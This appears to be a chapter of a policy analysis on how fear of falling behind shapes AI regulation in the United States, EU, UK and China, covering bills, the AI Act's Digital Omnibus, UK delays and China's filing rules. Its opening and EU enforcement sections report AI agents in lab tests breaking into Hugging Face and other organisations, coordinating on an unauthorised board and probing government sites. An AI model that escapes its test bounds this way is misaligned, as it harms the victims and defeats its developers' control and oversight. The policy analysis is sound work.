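Incidents in the summer of 2026 made it harder for opponents of regulation to call the catastrophes in these bills speculative. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI said that its agents had also probed US government websites, and it paused training of its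 latest models.

These incidents changed the debate by giving legislators a specific harm to write rules about. The harm came from American laboratories, so a comparison with China did little to excuse it. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several bills that respond to such breaches. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into systems. Another bill would have a federal standards agency write security rules for organisations that use agents.

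Industry leaders also began to say governments should supervise their work, and some called for slower development. Trump resisted, saying in September that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Phoning in to a conference that month, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and suggested that those spreading it might be helping China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

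He responded to the incidents with an accord, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, as the Czech technology site Smartmania notes in *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*.

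Outside audits were among the duties Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, so the accord's written commitments go further than SB 53's requirements. But the audits are voluntary, and a company under pressure from a competitor can drop one that would delay it. As in the formal models of racing firms, companies are more likely to keep to an accord if each can see in time whether the others are complying. Without a common enforcer, much depends on whether the auditors publish what they find.

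### Congress and Trump after the midterms

On 28 September, in its last week before the elections, the Senate seemed unlikely to pass anything on AI except a weak measure on electricity prices, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, and will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so states may act before Congress does.

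In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is weaker evidence of demand for safety rules than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres. Many voters dislike data centres because of their electricity bills, and on the same day voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict the centres. When the Associated Press and NORC asked about AI itself in a September poll, 64 percent of Americans said it was developing too fast.

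Trump's tone on AI rules changed five days after the election, though less than it first appears. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, an interviewer asked him whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. "I don't mind guardrails," he replied. He added that he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", and he was open to working with Democrats, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Two months earlier, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had reported that he was not against some guardrails. Less than two weeks after the interview, he told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

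Trump also told CBS, incorrectly, that China has no guardrails. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before some services reach the public. When the interviewer suggested that China's totalitarian system served as a guardrail, Trump answered that what Xi says goes, according to Smartmania. He may have meant that Xi could lift any rule that got in the way.

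The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and introduced it in June 2026. It would require developers to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power goes beyond anything in Biden's order, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

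Republican support has depended on preempting state laws. In the same month, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version also adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte has not agreed to these changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

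Under the three-year ban, a state that wants to be stricter than Washington would have to wait. Trahan's rewrite would make the federal law a minimum that states such as California or New York could keep adding to. Companies prefer a single national rule because they would otherwise have to follow the strictest state's rules in practice. Opponents of state laws say one state could slow the whole country this way.

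Other Democrats want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, has proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and look into the causes of incidents. None of these proposals had become law by 4 December, and the Associated Press found no clear agreement on what a final bill should include. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that deals partly with the cost of data centres, and lawmakers from both parties were trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

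Democrats cannot pass a safety law alone. They need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate on most bills, which means at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes these hurdles as a protection against heavy-handed rules. The institute, which favours limited government, also raises an objection unrelated to China: a president could use the power to shut down dangerous models to punish companies whose models produce content the president dislikes. It wants a clear numerical threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge. As an example, it cites a draft by Anthropic that uses almost the same figures as SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion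 in damage.

A story Trump told CBS gives some support to this objection. He said the Justice Department had warned the head of a large AI company to prepare for prison, and that the man then changed everything. Trump did not name the man or the offence, and Smartmania notes that nobody has confirmed the account. If it is true, the government already restrains AI companies through threats that no published rule governs. With a written law, companies would at least know what they had to do.

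### Three premises behind the case against rules

Trump's worry about "a deep second position" depends on an argument that its supporters rarely spell out. Abiri does so in order to attack it. He calls it the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could, so that a country should win first and regulate later. He thinks that three things must be true for this to make sense:

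- A burst of speed can produce a lasting lead, one that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race, so removing them produces a real gain in speed.
- Reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hasty, lightly governed release takes away.

Abiri responds to the concern about speed by arguing that well-designed rules often help an industry, as he thinks environmental and financial regulation have done. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. None of these industries is much like frontier AI. But his broader point, that a rule's design matters more than its existence, fits the American record, since most of the expensive duties failed to become law and the remaining ones are cheap to comply with.

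The size of the lead determines how much delay a rule can cause before China catches up. If China trails by seven months, a rule that delayed American developers once, by one month, would leave them six months ahead. A rule that permanently slowed them by 10 percent would use up the seven-month lead in 70 months, or almost six years, if China kept its present pace. (It would take longer if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American ones.) A compulsory six-month review before each release would leave American products only one month ahead, even if research continued during the review. The argument that rules would lose the race is therefore serious when applied to long reviews and pauses, but weak when applied to a duty to report an accident within 15 days.

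### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence that leads are short-lived comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

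Abiri attributes the convergence to diffusion, the spread of a leader's knowledge to its followers. Developers made about two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 available for others to download and study. Researchers change jobs often, and by 2022 nearly half of the world's top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China. The cost of matching older models also falls quickly. Training a model at the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. The Chinese firm DeepSeek said it spent about $6 million training a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, though Abiri adds that its full development costs were probably much higher.

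These figures exaggerate how far China had caught up. When the best models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores must shrink, even if one model is still much better at harder work. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and many of the questions they ask are easy enough for either model. Cheaper training also helps the leader, who can spend the savings on a better model.

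Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a measure that combines many tests and so is steadier than a single test. It estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

A model is open, or open-weight, if its developer lets anyone download it, and closed if people can use it only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This delay does not measure the gap between the United States and China, because American companies, especially Meta, had released some of those open models.

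By September 2026 the two gaps were harder to tell apart, because Chinese companies had released the strongest open models. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave its top score, 58, to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with two other Chinese models close behind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). A difference of nearly 12 points is large, but the index does not convert points into months. It also leaves out unreleased models, including those that companies use internally, where American laboratories may be further ahead.

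The distinction matters for policy because the two gaps involve different dangers. The gap between countries affects military power and what each government fears from the other. The gap between open and closed models shows how soon a criminal or terrorist group can run a capable model without safeguards. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the gap between open and closed models would widen, but the gap between countries might not change.

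On this evidence, American companies have stayed ahead for more than three years, but only by continuing to advance, and a rival has usually reached the same point within about a year. The Regulation Sacrifice depends on a lead so secure that the winner can stop and regulate afterwards, and nothing in these measurements suggests that such a lead is near.

This also weakens an older argument for regulation. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from around 2023, argued that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind because its lead was so large. It predicted that chip controls would keep China from training the next generation of models. Abiri also supports regulation, but for the opposite reason, that no country stays ahead for long. Events since the essay fit Abiri's premise better.

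### Whether a lead is itself a safeguard

Those who want to put the lead first can make a good reply to Abiri: a few months may be enough. If AI systems speed up AI research, a seven-month delay covers more and more progress. If the pace doubled, the same delay would leave the follower twice as far behind in capability. A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that early advantages in AI can build on themselves in this way. Even a lead that does not grow is useful for defense. The first country with a model that finds software flaws can fix those in its own power grid and banks before an enemy has a similar model.

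Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian states had stolen AI and used it for spying, propaganda and military power. On this view, American leadership is a safeguard because the alternative is Chinese leadership. Abiri replies that racing gives adversaries the same capabilities a few months later and leaves everyone with the dangers. In the near term, he fears disinformation and cyberattacks, and he wants rules that would require developers to label synthetic media and platforms to pay for foreseeable harm. Within a few years, he expects models to help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, he fears that competitors will deploy systems they cannot control.

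His own evidence on diffusion makes the first two harder to defend. American rules bind American companies, so if a Chinese open model matches the American frontier within a year, a propagandist or a terrorist can use that model instead, and the rule will have achieved little more than a delay. Like a short lead, the delay may still be worth having because defenders can use it to prepare. But if a few months are too short to justify speed, it is hard to argue that they justify restraint, unless the restraint requires little sacrifice.

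Accidents and loss of control are different, because the danger begins with whoever builds the most advanced system. While American companies lead, the builder is most likely to be American. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American developer and were part of its own tests. A federal rule on how companies isolate such tests would have applied to that developer, and Chinese models would not have made the rule pointless. Leading in capability does not protect a country from failures at its own laboratories, and the further ahead those laboratories are, the less they can learn from others' mistakes.

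## European Union and United Kingdom: AI rules under fear of falling behind

The European Union and the United Kingdom are both well behind the United States and China in frontier AI. Slowing their own developers would do little to reduce the global danger, because most of the companies that create it are elsewhere. They could still lose the developers they have, along with investment and early access to new products. However, they can offer companies access to customers. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company that wants to sell to them must follow EU law wherever its laboratories are.

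In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, legal scholar Anu Bradford describes one result of this. When making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, a company applies the EU's rules everywhere, so those rules also affect people outside the EU, who have no vote on them.

A developer has more reason to comply with an expensive rule in a large market than in a small one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that complying with a rule costs a developer €200 million a year and that its EU business earns €1 billion before that cost. The developer stays and complies. Britain has about 15 percent as many people as the EU, so the same business there might earn €150 million, and if Britain alone had the rule, the developer would do better to leave. But if Britain copied an existing EU rule, the developer would already have done most of the work, and complying in Britain would cost it very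 little.

Companies have threatened to leave the EU over its AI rules, but more often they have held back individual products. Abiri cites a May 2023 report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might pull out of the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI law. Within days he said it had no such plans, and OpenAI still operates there. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until the following year.

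### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties start on different dates. Most of it regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software used to screen job applicants or assess loan applicants, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, a provider must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make sure a person can oversee the system, and show that it complies with the Act.

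Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the versatile models on which other companies build products. All providers must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, secure it against theft, report serious incidents and reduce any large-scale risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

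A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

These duties resemble California's, and a developer does not need permission from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to release a model. The difference is in enforcement after release. The Commission can run its own evaluations, demand corrections and, in extreme cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

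### The Draghi report and the Digital Omnibus

Less than six weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report the Commission had requested. Draghi traced much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and American developers had produced about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017. Close to 30 percent of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

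Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that this burden fell hardest on small companies. He also blamed scarce venture capital and a single market still divided along national borders, and he called for at least €750 billion a year in extra investment. The AI Act cannot have caused the gap he described, since none of its duties applied yet. His report meant that EU officials defending a digital law now had to show that European companies could afford it. In September 2025 he asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks.

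Two months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It made these changes to the timetable:

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
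| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The duties on general-purpose models stayed as they were, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes.

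The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay mainly to administrative failure. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for complying, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would check compliance. This is a fair reason even for people who want strict rules, because companies can't follow standards that haven't been finished. The law also cites competitiveness as a reason to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product-safety laws.

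Missing standards do not explain all of the changes, some of which lighten the rules permanently. Machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk regime to its own safety law, which the Commission must update with similar requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to help them learn. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system that the Act had reserved for the smallest ones.

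The postponed duties fall on a large number of companies, many of them European, that build AI into hiring software, medical devices or lifts. The surviving duties on the most powerful models fall mostly on American companies, with France's Mistral the best-known European exception. Because the EU does not lead in AI, it has less to lose by regulating the most powerful models than by regulating its own manufacturers. This pattern is what one would expect from a government worried about its own industry, but no EU document gives that as a motive. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since the missing standards concerned the high-risk rules.

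Fear of falling behind did not stop EU lawmakers from banning software that undresses people in photographs, even as they eased other duties. Such software gives European companies no useful edge. Offenders risk fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used another law to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

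### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. As American companies, they had little reason to tell the Commission first except that they sell in the EU.

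In late August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Providers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found the supervisors very cooperative before August and reads the requests as the end of that grace period.

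The Commission then turned to the break-ins. In September a spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, and the Commission said it was building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

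Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. After four months, the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model under these powers.

A case over the break-ins would be legally difficult because it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, and its duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

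The difficulty extends beyond this case because control over market access gives a regulator only limited power. The EU can set conditions for whatever a developer sells in Europe, but a developer could keep its most capable model for its own use, and that model could do harm before there was any product to regulate. The EU would then have to rely on the developer's wish to keep selling its other models there.

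Enforcement also depends on whether the Commission can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as the amount of computing power a company used. The AI Office has some help, including a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

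Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has used the race as an argument for these powers. She said that pressure from intense competition could lead companies to sell products they had not tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Trump, who sees the race as an argument against such powers, has accused the EU of aiming its technology laws at American companies. A large fine could therefore start a trade dispute, a risk that California does not face when it regulates.

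### Britain tests models but has no frontier law

Britain began by building expertise. In November 2023, around the time of its Bletchley summit on AI safety, it founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The institute's budget is roughly eight times that of its American equivalent, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it can test only the ones that companies choose to share.

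Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to go further. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the party's manifesto commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers planned a short bill to require those companies to give their models to the institute for testing, but had not introduced it by early December 2026.

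In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The new name matched the language of the new American administration, but the institute kept testing models for much the same dangers, so the lack of an AI bill is better evidence of a retreat.

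Ministers' reasons for the delay are harder to establish because the most direct evidence is anonymous. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports two accounts that Labour sources gave The Guardian. One source said there were still no hard proposals. Another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas 2024 and that ministers held it back because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The article also attributes the delay to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeats that explanation, but it draws on the same reporting and so adds no independent evidence.

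The government said at the time that it was refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course", according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The LabourList article, whose author wants a law, attributes the delay to "competing priorities". Other government actions do fit the anonymous accounts. Peter Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington, drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. In September 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, talked of making the country the most attractive home for fast-growing technology firms, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reports. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, his successor, Kendall (2026), called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and said that Britain needed more control over it.

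Deference to Trump cannot fully explain the delay, which has continued after that deference ended. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point and that nations must agree on keeping humans in control, although Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails. Yet 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which sets out Burnham's plans, mentions no law on frontier developers. It promises a cabinet committee on AI, an international agreement under Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and another £500 million for testing models and defending against AI-powered cyberattacks.

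The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would regulate the likely victims of an AI attack but not AI developers. When ministers promised in October to consider adding AI incidents to the bill, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

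Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and the UK Parliament's human rights committee asked for a general AI law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that Sobel's bill is unlikely to pass without government support and that ministers have rejected an emergency "kill switch".

The institute's position may give ministers a further reason to wait. ITPro notes that the institute once again sees major American models before their release. A law would give it a right to this access, but while companies grant access voluntarily, the government has reason to avoid annoying them during negotiations. A British law that required developers to test their models and report incidents would give them little reason to leave, because those that sell in the EU already have to do both and would face little added cost. The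 risk of firms leaving is a stronger objection to rules that go beyond the EU's, such as official approval before a company trains a frontier model. City AM cites a YouGov poll in which 90 percent of people supported that requirement.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

Both governments have acted as though rules reduce innovation, and there is good evidence that some do. Much of that evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

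Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They found that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. These effects are large, but they cover only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison also measures the law's effect only if nothing else changed the gap between EU and American investment. Anything else that raised American investment in 2018 would make the GDPR look more harmful than it was.

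*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the drop in new apps matters more than the exits. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the GDPR reduces consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, but they did not put a value on the privacy that people gained. Because nearly any app can reach a European user, the study also had no good comparison group of unaffected apps, and other changes in the store could account for part of the fall.

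*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) made a sharper comparison using French labour regulations, many of which apply once a company has 50 employees. If these rules discourage innovation, companies just below the limit should avoid the growth that a successful invention brings. In the data, the share of companies that patent does drop just below 50 employees, and companies of that size respond less than others when demand for their products rises. The researchers estimated that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 percent. The loss was mostly in small improvements, because companies with radical ideas expected to grow far beyond 50 employees anyway and were hardly affected by the limit.

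The Omnibus addresses a similar problem by extending some privileges of small companies to those that have just outgrown that category. This helps companies near the old limit but creates a new limit higher up.

The evidence on the other side usually comes from environmental rules. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental regulation pushes companies to find better methods, whose savings can partly or even fully cover the cost of complying. Abiri relies on this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, to claim that rules can help an industry. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally do little harm to competitiveness and lead companies to invent cleaner technology. But the benefits do not seem large enough to repay the regulated companies, which counts against Porter and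 van der Linde's stronger claim that the savings can cover the full cost.

Bradford accepts that rules have costs but denies that they explain why Europe is behind in technology. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she gives four other reasons why the United States has produced the large technology companies. It has one large market with one main language, while European companies face many national markets. Its investors provide far more venture capital. Its bankruptcy laws and business culture are more forgiving of failure, and it has attracted more skilled immigrants. Europe was behind before the GDPR, which fits her argument. Draghi's report lists some of the same causes, though politicians who cite it tend to mention regulation first.

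Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, yet it has not become a rival to the United States in AI. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that much of the technology shaping the country's economy and security comes from abroad. The comparison is rough and cannot isolate the effect of AI rules, because Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and its investors are less wealthy than America's.

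### From apps to frontier models

Researchers cannot yet study the AI Act as Jia and colleagues studied the GDPR, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since August. They could look for companies that changed their plans in advance, but the Omnibus has made such changes harder to identify by moving the dates. For now, there are surveys, such as one by Barclays, reported by City AM, in which 62 percent of executives considered Britain a more attractive base than Europe. The survey measures impressions, and the executives may have been thinking of taxes or language as much as AI law.

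The GDPR results should apply best to small companies that build high-risk products. Much of the compliance work, such as writing documentation and hiring a lawyer, costs about the same whatever a company's size. If that work costs €1 million, it takes 20% of a start-up's €5 million budget but only 0.01% of a €10 billion budget. The start-up may give up or never begin, as many app developers seem to have done. On this evidence, the EU had a reasonable case for easing the high-risk rules on small firms.

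By the same reasoning, the duties on frontier models look affordable, since only very rich companies can train such models. The French result also applies poorly here, because a company can stay at 49 employees and still do good business, but one that keeps its training below 10²⁵ operations to avoid the EU's safety duties has given up competing at the frontier. The threshold might still matter to a European company deciding whether to compete there.

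These studies also leave out the main benefit of a safety rule, which is the accidents it prevents. Janssen and colleagues could count the apps that vanished, but no one can count prevented accidents in a similar way. The studies also measured deals, apps and patents, whereas a frontier developer worries mostly about time. None of them estimates how long the AI Act's testing duties delay a release, which is the figure a government afraid of falling behind would most need.

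## China: controlling AI services while speeding up their development

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* estimates that getting a public AI service onto China's official register typically takes two to five months. That is a long wait when Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. Chinese companies have still stayed within reach of the frontier, largely because the filing system doesn't cover all their work. ChinaTalk notes that it exempts internal use of AI, non-public research and business abroad. A laboratory can therefore train its next model while officials examine the chatbot built on the last one.

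### What a public AI service must pass

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, requires a filing for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most general chatbots. The developer assesses its own training data, model and safety measures, or pays an outside firm to do so, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. That office can try out the service before passing the application to the national office. A company that only connects its app to a model already on the register goes through a simpler local registration.

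A national standard that took effect in November 2025 says what the assessment should cover. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, the developer must

- sample every source of training data and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy";
- keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for catching forbidden material, and update it every week;
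- write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and show that at least 90 percent of the sampled answers contain none of them;
- write at least 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer, and another 500 that it must not refuse.

The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter removes the bad ones, so a model can fail one question in ten and still pass. The questions it must not refuse include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer has to teach its chatbot to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject.

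DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped write the standard, which probably kept it within what companies can manage. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the strictest parts while companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. After a major update, the standard calls only for the company to repeat its own assessment, so the long wait seems to apply mainly to new services rather than to each new version.

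The register grew from 346 services in March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), to 748 at the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245, and the simpler local lists held another 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals leave out applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned, so they can't show how hard the review is to pass.

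Violations can bring severe penalties. The CAC can take down a service that has not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and prosecutors have brought criminal charges against the founder of a companion app, Alien Chat, over pornographic content that its AI generated.

### From the April draft to the July text

The filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the final text followed in July. The table compares the draft, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Translation* (2023), with the final version in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

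| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covers research and development as well as public services | Exempts research, development and use that do not serve the public |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before serving the public | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
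| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must act promptly and tell the authorities, but have no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identities | No such clause |
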